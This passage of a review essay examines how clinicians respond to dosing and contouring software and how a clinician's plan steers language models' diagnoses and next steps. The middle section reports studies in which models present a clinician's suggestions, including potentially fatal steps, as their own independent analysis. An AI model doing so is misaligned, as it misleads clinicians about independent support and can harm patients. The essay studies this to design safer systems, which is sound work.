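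The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe doses, but this includes cases where the doctor didn't stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague, if available, would probably have caught most of those.

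In ordinary use, doctors might stop even fewer than 83% of unsafe doses, because the unsafe doses here were extreme and therefore easier to spot. Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe doses. If one recommendation in ten were unsafe, doctors who behaved this way would stop 83 of 100 unsafe doses and 261 of 900 safe ones, so about three quarters of the doses they stopped would be safe. Stopping a safe dose isn't necessarily a mistake, since a doctor may reasonably prefer another, but doing it this often would remove much of the software's effect.

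The changes in the doctors' own doses are more worrying, because a doctor can refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still move towards it. The vasopressor dose moved by an average of 0.01 micrograms per kg per minute after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues suggest that unsafe advice had less influence because it was so far from normal practice. That fits the fluid doses, which moved by 80 ml an hour after safe advice and 40 after unsafe advice, but not the vasopressor doses.

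Doctors probably changed their doses more after unsafe advice because they started further from the software's dose. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for 19 of the same 38 doctors, final vasopressor doses were 0.04 from the software's after safe advice and 0.30 after unsafe advice. If the average shifts were towards the software's dose, doctors closed about a fifth of the gap in both cases (0.01 of 0.05, and 0.08 of 0.38). This is a rough estimate from averages in two overlapping groups, but Festor and colleagues also found that the fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

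The best argument for a deviation limit in any of these studies is that, if doctors move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever dose they see, the most extreme recommendations will move them furthest. With a limit of 0.05 around the doctor's own dose, closing a fifth of the gap would change the dose by 0.01 instead of 0.08. This argument is about safety rather than trust. The experiment can't show whether control made the doctors trust the software, because all of them had full control over their prescriptions.

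Other safeguards helped less than one might hope. The eye-tracking glasses showed that doctors looked more at the software's screen when the advice was unsafe, with 962 fixations on average compared with 704. But they did not look significantly more at the explanations, and they did not go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. They had rated the explanations fairly useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they looked at them. With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

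Requests for a second opinion were more promising. They rose from 40% before any advice to 57% after unsafe advice, and the doctors whom unsafe advice had influenced most tended to be among those who asked. Two junior doctors who had stopped the unsafe dose changed their minds when the nurse argued for it. Such persuasion would not change a fixed limit, but the doctor could still type in the dangerous dose.

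### Pharmacists who liked the software and kept their own doses

Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high doses and fail to cure the infection at low ones. In *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems* (Liu, Barreto and colleagues, 2023), 13 hospital pharmacists at the Mayo Clinic discussed a program for dosing it. Pharmacists there have authority to choose the regimen. Nine agreed that the program could improve their decisions.

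Each pharmacist then proposed a regimen for eight intensive-care cases before seeing the program's. The two regimens differed in 88 of the 104 evaluations, and in 69 of those 88 (78%) the pharmacists kept their own. The program's regimen was therefore the final choice in at most 35 of the 104 evaluations, including the 16 in which the two already agreed.

Some refused because they didn't know what the program had taken into account, which the researchers had not explained in detail. Others planned to start with a high dose and check the blood soon afterwards, or had considered vial size. One said, "I like my dosing better". Nobody knows which regimens were right, so the refusals could have been sound judgement or missed opportunities.

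In the 19 evaluations where pharmacists were willing to change, the main reason was that the two regimens were already close. Some said they would split the difference. This suggests that pharmacists would accept a limited recommendation more often, although it would also change the dose less. Of all these studies, this one comes closest to supporting the claim about acceptance.

Suppose a pharmacist proposes 1,000 mg and the program's dose is 1,500 mg. If pharmacists accept 22% of such recommendations in full and reject the rest, the average dose rises by 110 mg. If the program could move the pharmacist's dose by at most 100 mg, pharmacists might accept 90% of its recommendations, and the average dose would rise by 90 mg. The acceptance rate would quadruple, but the program would change the average dose slightly less. The limit would also give many patients a small change instead of giving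 fewer patients a large one, which is better only if small changes help.

Only 13 pharmacists took part, all at one hospital, and they did not choose between a limited and an unlimited program. They may have accepted regimens close to their own because these seemed more plausible, not because they felt more in control.

### Advice that departed from the guidelines

Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues (2026), in *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, asked 12 general practitioners and 12 specialists to compare a program's advice with the clinical guidelines it departed from, for 18 patients in three groups. The program recommended combinations of diabetes drugs, not exact doses.

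Many doctors found the advice medically reasonable but did not follow it. In the first group, the program recommended replacing one type of drug with another, and general practitioners objected to the cost and the side effects. In the second, the program recommended replacing insulin with a tablet, and general practitioners preferred to reduce the insulin gradually. In the third, the program recommended stopping drugs in patients whose blood glucose was still high, and both groups of doctors were reluctant. The paper gives no acceptance rate.

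Refusing may well have been justified. In old records, 65% of patients whose treatment matched the program's advice had reached their glucose and weight targets, compared with 54% of those whose treatment followed the guidelines. With 34 patients in one group and 37 in the other, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The study offers little support for a limit around the clinician's own plan, because it measured departure from the guidelines, not from that plan. In the same records, doctors had strictly followed the guidelines in only 14.5% of cases, so advice that departs from a guideline may still agree with what the doctor wanted. There is also no natural way to measure the distance between one drug and another.

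The preference for reducing insulin gradually is more relevant. A program that could recommend 30 units this week and 25 the next, instead of stopping 35 units at once, might meet that objection. Limiting each step would give the doctor a chance to return to the earlier dose. No one has tested whether doctors would follow such advice more often.

### A worse starting point gives a worse result

Unlike the other medical studies, the one on bladder radiotherapy has a known right answer. The bladder changes shape as it fills, so software can redraw the target's outline on a new scan, and a doctor then corrects it. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, tested whether the corrected outline depends on the one the doctor starts from.

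Thirteen physicians corrected outlines for ten treatment sessions. Each session appeared on three separate occasions, each time with an outline drawn by a different method, and the physicians didn't know which method had been used. The researchers chose 13 sections of the outline where two of the methods disagreed by more than 5 mm and where nearby landmarks, such as bone, showed the correct position.

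The physicians' corrections did not fully remove the effect of the starting outline. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the outline that started further from the correct position also ended further from it. The physicians noticed the worse outlines and corrected them more in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but not enough. On average, about 70% of the original error remained, so an outline that was 10 mm off would still be about 7 mm off after review.

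The share of the error that remained ranged from 43% for the best physician to 103% for the worst, who on average corrected nothing. It was 12 to 13 percentage points lower for physicians with at least two years' experience drawing such outlines than for less experienced ones. Even with a 3 mm safety margin around the combined corrected outline, 23% of the missed areas would have received an effective dose below 95% of the intended level, compared with 8% with a 7 mm margin. These areas were small, typically 1.4% of the target.

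Every physician could have redrawn the whole outline, but this control did not lead to justified use of the model. In the forecasting experiments, seeing the model's forecasts also moved people toward them. People who saw the forecasts and could change them freely ended up 8 percentiles from the model on average, while people who forecast without seeing them ended up 19 percentiles away. Moving closer helped because the model forecast better than they did.

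The effect may be weaker for doses, since redrawing an outline takes minutes while typing a different number takes seconds. The researchers also chose sections for their large errors. Still, the study is a good reason to ask for the clinician's dose before showing the model's. If the software wrongly suggests 30 units and a doctor edits that to 27, recording 27 as the clinician's proposal would centre the deviation limit on a dose skewed by the software's mistake.

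The study doesn't support a limit around the clinician's dose in every case. If a careless doctor drew an outline and software corrected it only lightly, the result would presumably have the opposite problem.

### The closest test of putting the person's number first

None of these medical studies varied how much control clinicians had and measured the effect on their trust in the software. The closest test is Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, a field experiment at a drinks vending machine business. Workers received an algorithm's advice on which products to stock. On average they were reluctant to follow it, but they became more willing once the algorithm took their own sales forecasts into account.

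This resembles software that starts from the clinician's proposal, and it involved real workers doing their own jobs. But the result has two possible explanations. The workers may have valued having a say, or the advice may have moved closer to what they would have done anyway. Only the first would support the claim about control. If the second is right, a limit makes advice more acceptable because people have to change less.

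An experiment could test whether doctors accept a recommendation more often because they know their own dose counted or because it changes their dose less. Suppose a doctor proposes 12 units, the model's dose is 16 and the limit is 2. One group of doctors would see 14 units and be told that the software had started from their own dose. A second group would also see 14 units but would be told this only after the experiment. A third would see 16 units. The first two groups would see the same numbers, so if the first accepted more recommendations, the reason would be knowing that their own dose had counted. If the second group accepted more than the third, the reason would be the smaller change.

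The experiment could also measure whether doctors' use of the software was justified, if it used simulated patients whose best dose is known. A doctor who moves from 12 to 14 has used the software well if the best dose is 16 but, however much they trust it, has made the treatment worse if the best dose is 11.

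## Language models shown a clinician's plan before they answer

When the software described so far uses a clinician's dose, it receives a number and applies a formula. Doctors also describe their plans to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask for a second opinion. The plan is then part of the model's input. There is no formula for how strongly it will affect the answer, so researchers have to measure the effect.

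Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how seeing a clinician's plan affects a language model's answers about diagnoses and next steps, such as blood tests, scans and referrals. They did not study doses, so their results can only suggest what might happen with a dose.

### The same cases with and without a clinician's view

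The researchers took 61 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between January 2024 and January 2026, and cut each one off before the doctors' discussion began. They tested eight models, some at several settings for how much the model reasons before answering, which made 21 configurations. Each configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

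- The model received only the case.
- The model also received an expert view, with a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one, and sensible next steps.
- The model instead received a misleading view, with the right diagnosis missing from the list and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest.

The instructions asked for an independent analysis and told the model not to mimic the clinician, but its answers still moved towards the clinician's view. In the median configuration, the share of answers with at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's rose from 65.8% to 93.5% when the model saw the expert's list. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

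The expert view raised the share of cases in which the model listed the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and the misleading view lowered it by 5.4 points. All 21 configurations improved with the expert view, and 14 became significantly worse with the misleading one. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

The models gained 20.4 points when the expert's list contained the right diagnosis, but they could have done this by copying it. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. The models lost 5.4 points when the list didn't contain the right diagnosis, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

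Suppose a doctor's list includes the right diagnosis for 80 of 100 patients, and a model working alone finds it for 75% of patients, whether or not the doctor did. With the study's average changes, the results would be:

| | Model works alone | Model sees the doctor's list |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose diagnosis is on the model's list | 75 | 90 |
| Patients whose diagnosis is on at least one of the two lists | 95 | 94 |

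The model appears far more accurate after seeing the doctor's list, but the two together miss slightly more diagnoses than when the model answers without it. Sharing the list could still help the doctor choose among the candidates, because it also made every configuration more likely to rank the right diagnosis first.

The loss varied widely between cases. Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o plans that real clinicians had written for six other cases. Five of these cases had plans that lacked the right diagnosis. Given those plans, the model still found the diagnosis every time in three of the five cases, but in another its success rate fell from 90% to 2.2%.

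### Repeating harmful suggestions

The misleading views contained 246 next steps that clinicians judged potentially harmful, on a scale from mild harm to death. This table shows the share that three of the configurations repeated at least once in 20 answers:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
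| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |

The clinician's input did not cause all of these repeats, because a model may suggest a bad step unprompted. Gemini 3 Pro's average overlap with the harmful steps rose by at most about half a percentage point after the misleading view, so it would probably have made most of its harmful suggestions anyway. GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34.2 points.

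One remedy is to run the same question 20 times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. Averaged over all configurations, this reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, and the share of mildly harmful ones from 58.4% to 21.8%. It kept 73.1% of the experts' helpful steps and removed 20.5%; the models never repeated the rest. The filter worked less well for the models that copied most consistently. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in most of its answers.

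The reduction would be smaller for a doctor who normally reads one answer. A step that appears in 10% of answers has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20, so the study usually counts it as repeated. A doctor who reads one answer would see that step only 10% of the time, so the filter removes only a 10% risk. If a step appears in 60% of answers, the filter raises the risk from 60% to about 76%, because the step passes the majority test that often.

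Another remedy is to state the clinician's uncertainty. The researchers put a sentence beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's view and tested this on three models. When GPT-5 ran without extra reasoning, the misleading view had reduced its success rate from 75.5% to 65.1%, and the added sentence closed that gap. The benefit of the expert view remained. The researchers added the sentence to both good and bad views, so a hospital could insert it automatically.

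The researchers also tried telling the model that the clinician was inexperienced, and combining this with the earlier prompt. Across the three models, these prompts cut the share of moderately harmful steps that appeared in most answers from 24.2% to 1.2%. The share for potentially fatal steps was already low, and fell from 3.7% to 2.9%.

With extra reasoning, GPT-5 was less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis but also less likely to correct a wrong one. When it had chosen the wrong diagnosis and a simulated clinician argued for the right one, it switched 86.4% of the time without extra reasoning and about 26% of the time with it. When it had chosen the right diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, it switched 45.7% of the time without extra reasoning and about 6% of the time with it. GPT-4o switched almost every time in both situations.

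### An unmeasured pull towards the clinician

An explicit budget, like the one in the sepsis optimiser, sets a numerical limit on how far the software may move from the clinician's dose, so anyone can work out how it reached its recommendation. If the clinician proposes 12 units of insulin, the model's dose is 16 and the limit is 2, the software recommends 14.

A language model that reads "I plan to give 12 units" might answer 13. The doctor can't tell whether it would have answered 13 without the plan, or would have answered 16 and moved three quarters of the way to the doctor's dose. A hospital could measure the plan's influence by asking for a dose with and without it, but one measurement would not be enough, because in the diagnostic study the influence varied with the model, the case and the wording.

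Lopez and colleagues use the term "content steering" for this effect, in which the model includes more of the clinician's suggestions in what it presents as its own analysis than it would have produced alone. They distinguish it from sycophancy, in which a model openly agrees with the user. Content steering is harder for a doctor to discount than open agreement because it looks like independent support.

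Suppose doctors' doses are right 80% of the time, and a model that answers without seeing them agrees with 80% of the right doses and 10% of the wrong ones. Its agreement raises the chance that a dose is right from 80% to 97%. If the model sees the dose first and agrees with 95% of the right doses and 70% of the wrong ones, its agreement raises that chance only to 84%, though the doctor would read the same reassuring answer in both cases.

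### Recording the model's answer first

Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before entering the clinician's reasoning, at least for models that conform easily. For dosing, the software could work as follows:

1. The clinician enters observations about the patient, such as "has stopped eating", but no plan.
2. The model calculates a dose, m, which the software stores without displaying it.
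3. The clinician enters a proposal, h.
4. The software displays both doses and the gap between them. If the clinician then discusses the case with the model, the software leaves the stored m unchanged.

Hiding the model's dose (m) until the clinician has entered their own (h) keeps the model from influencing the clinician's choice, which matters because clinicians can over-rely on advice too. It also gives researchers two independent doses for every patient.

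Telling the model not to mimic the clinician did not stop the plan from influencing the content of its answers, so the software has to withhold the plan from the model. This is difficult because clinicians often write observations and plans in the same sentence, as in "not eating, so cut the insulin to 10 units". The patient's chart also contains earlier doses, which may reveal what the clinician is likely to do next.

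Withholding the plan requires an extra entry from the clinician, which takes time on a busy ward. It also deprives the model of any information the plan carries about the patient. For example, an unusually low dose might reflect a danger that the clinician noticed but didn't write down. The software could get a second answer from the model after showing it the plan, and label that answer as influenced by the clinician. Comparing the two answers would show how far the plan had moved the model.

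### Setting limits on what the conversation may damage

Another approach lets the clinician and the software exchange information freely, but controls how often the exchange does harm. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, developed a method in which a person proposes a set of possible answers and the software replies with its own set, over as many rounds as the person wants. The user sets a maximum rate for each of two failures:

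- **Counterfactual harm:** the person's set included the right answer, but the software's set left it out.
- **A complementarity error:** the person's set missed the right answer, and so did the software's.

The user also defines when each failure counts. For example, counterfactual harm could count only if the person had the right answer in the latest round, in two consecutive rounds, or at any point in the conversation.

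In the experiments, a language model gave each possible answer y a probability p(y). The software included y in its set if

$$1-p(y)\le\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if the person's set includes } y\\ \lambda & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

If τ is 0.95 and λ is 0.80, an answer the person has proposed stays in the set with a probability of only 5%, while a new answer needs 20%. After each case, the software learns the right answer and adjusts the first threshold:

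$$\tau_{\text{next}}=\max\{0,\ \tau+\eta(E-\varepsilon)\}$$

Here E is 1 if counterfactual harm occurred and 0 if it didn't, ε is the maximum rate the user chose, and η is the step size. With ε at 5% and η at 0.1, each case with counterfactual harm raises τ by 0.095 and each case without it lowers τ by 0.005. The software adjusts λ in the same way for complementarity errors.

Noorani and colleagues proved that, over T cases, the rate of counterfactual harm is at most

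$$\varepsilon+\frac{1+\eta}{\eta T}$$

With the same settings, this is 16% after 100 cases and 6.1% after 1,000. The theorem holds however the person or the model behaves, even if the model copies the person. The method limits how often the software's set leaves out the right answer, whatever the cause, but it doesn't measure content steering.

To test the method on people, the researchers showed 50 participants images for one second and asked them to estimate the number of shapes. In the version with a 5% limit on counterfactual harm, people who had the right answer abandoned it 35.3% of the time when the software's set of answers excluded it and 5.1% of the time when the set included it. Some of this gap may arise because the same images are hard for both the software and people. But the researchers assigned the versions at random, and people abandoned right answers more often with a 30%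 limit than with a 5% limit. The medical test used synthetic patients and a language model in place of the clinician.

For dosing, the sets could be ranges. A doctor might propose 10 to 14 units, and the software might return 12 to 18. The doctor's range resembles a permitted range, except that the software may go outside it. The main obstacle is that the method needs the right answer after every case, and the right dose is rarely known.

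The guarantee also limits failures as a share of all cases. If doctors miss the right dose in 10% of patients, a 5% limit on complementarity errors would allow the software to miss it in half of those patients, the ones who most need its help.

### Wrong doses and confused units

Language models can also give a wrong dose without influence from a clinician. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians, gave a dangerously high dose of a heart drug. This example does not establish how often such errors occur. The company claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians use the tool.

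*Don't stop the heart* tested GPT-5-Chat on potassium replacement, in which a small overdose can cause a fatal heart rhythm. The model answered 20 cases three times each. Its accuracy, judged against a panel of clinicians, was 45%, rising to 65% when the prompt included the panel's dosing rules. Dosing errors were among the most frequent. Its stated confidence was high in every response, so it could not be used to identify errors. Some of the answers counted as errors may reflect differences of opinion, because outside clinicians agreed with the recommended treatment in only 66.8% of their evaluations.

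*Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025), an Oxford thesis, tested language models on simulated diabetes patients. The models, from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, sometimes matched or beat reinforcement-learning programs, but they also confused units and chose unsafe insulin doses.

A later simulation was more favourable to language models. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), the rate of severe low glucose in adults was 2.79% with a reinforcement-learning program and 1.60% with language-model controllers. In adolescents, the rates were 4.93% and 1.48%. The researchers suggest that the language models' coarser dose steps smoothed out extreme doses.

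Many of the models' errors come from failing to adapt a standard treatment to the patient. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested a system on the records of 277 patients and found that it more often misapplied drug knowledge to the patient's context than lacked it. *RxEval* (2026) found such errors in the newer models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, including a failure to infer kidney problems from blood tests and adjust the prescription. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), a model gave the standard schedule for lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, to a patient who was also taking carbamazepine. Carbamazepine speeds up the breakdown of lamotrigine, so the dose was too low.

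A deviation limit around the clinician's proposal would prevent only some of these errors:

| Error by the language model | Would the limit prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A dose ten times too high | Mostly, if the clinician's own dose is reasonable |
| Milligrams instead of micrograms | Only if the software compares doses in the same unit |
| A standard dose for a patient with weak kidneys | Only if the clinician has allowed for the kidneys |
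| The right amount at the wrong interval | No, unless the limit also covers the total over time |
| A copy of the clinician's own mistake | No |

A language model returns text, so the software must handle units carefully. If a clinician proposes 50 micrograms of a painkiller an hour and the model answers "50 mg", a program that compares only the numbers will miss a thousandfold difference in dose. The software has to read the amount, unit and interval, convert them, and then apply the limit itself. Writing the limit into the prompt would not be enough, since GPT-5-Chat still made many errors when given the potassium rules.

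*Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology* reports that GPT-5 repeatedly suggested 4 mg of zoledronic acid, a bone-strengthening drug, every six months for three years. Cancer doctors typically give it every 3 to 12 weeks and reassess after about two years. A limit on the size of each dose would not have detected the wrong interval, because the clinician could also have proposed 4 mg.

A second language model could check for errors that a limit misses, but such checks are not yet dependable. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, four tools checked 60 pediatric prescriptions for errors, with accuracies from 53.3% to 93.3%. All four were correct in both languages tested for only 23 of the prescriptions.

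If seeing the clinician's dose pulls the model's answer toward it, both the limit and the alert can miss an error. Suppose a doctor means to enter 20 units of insulin but types 200, and the model, having seen that number, answers 190. This is within a 10% limit around the typed dose, and the gap is too small to trigger an alert for large differences. If the software had stored the model's answer of 20 before the doctor typed anything, the tenfold gap would have triggered the alert.
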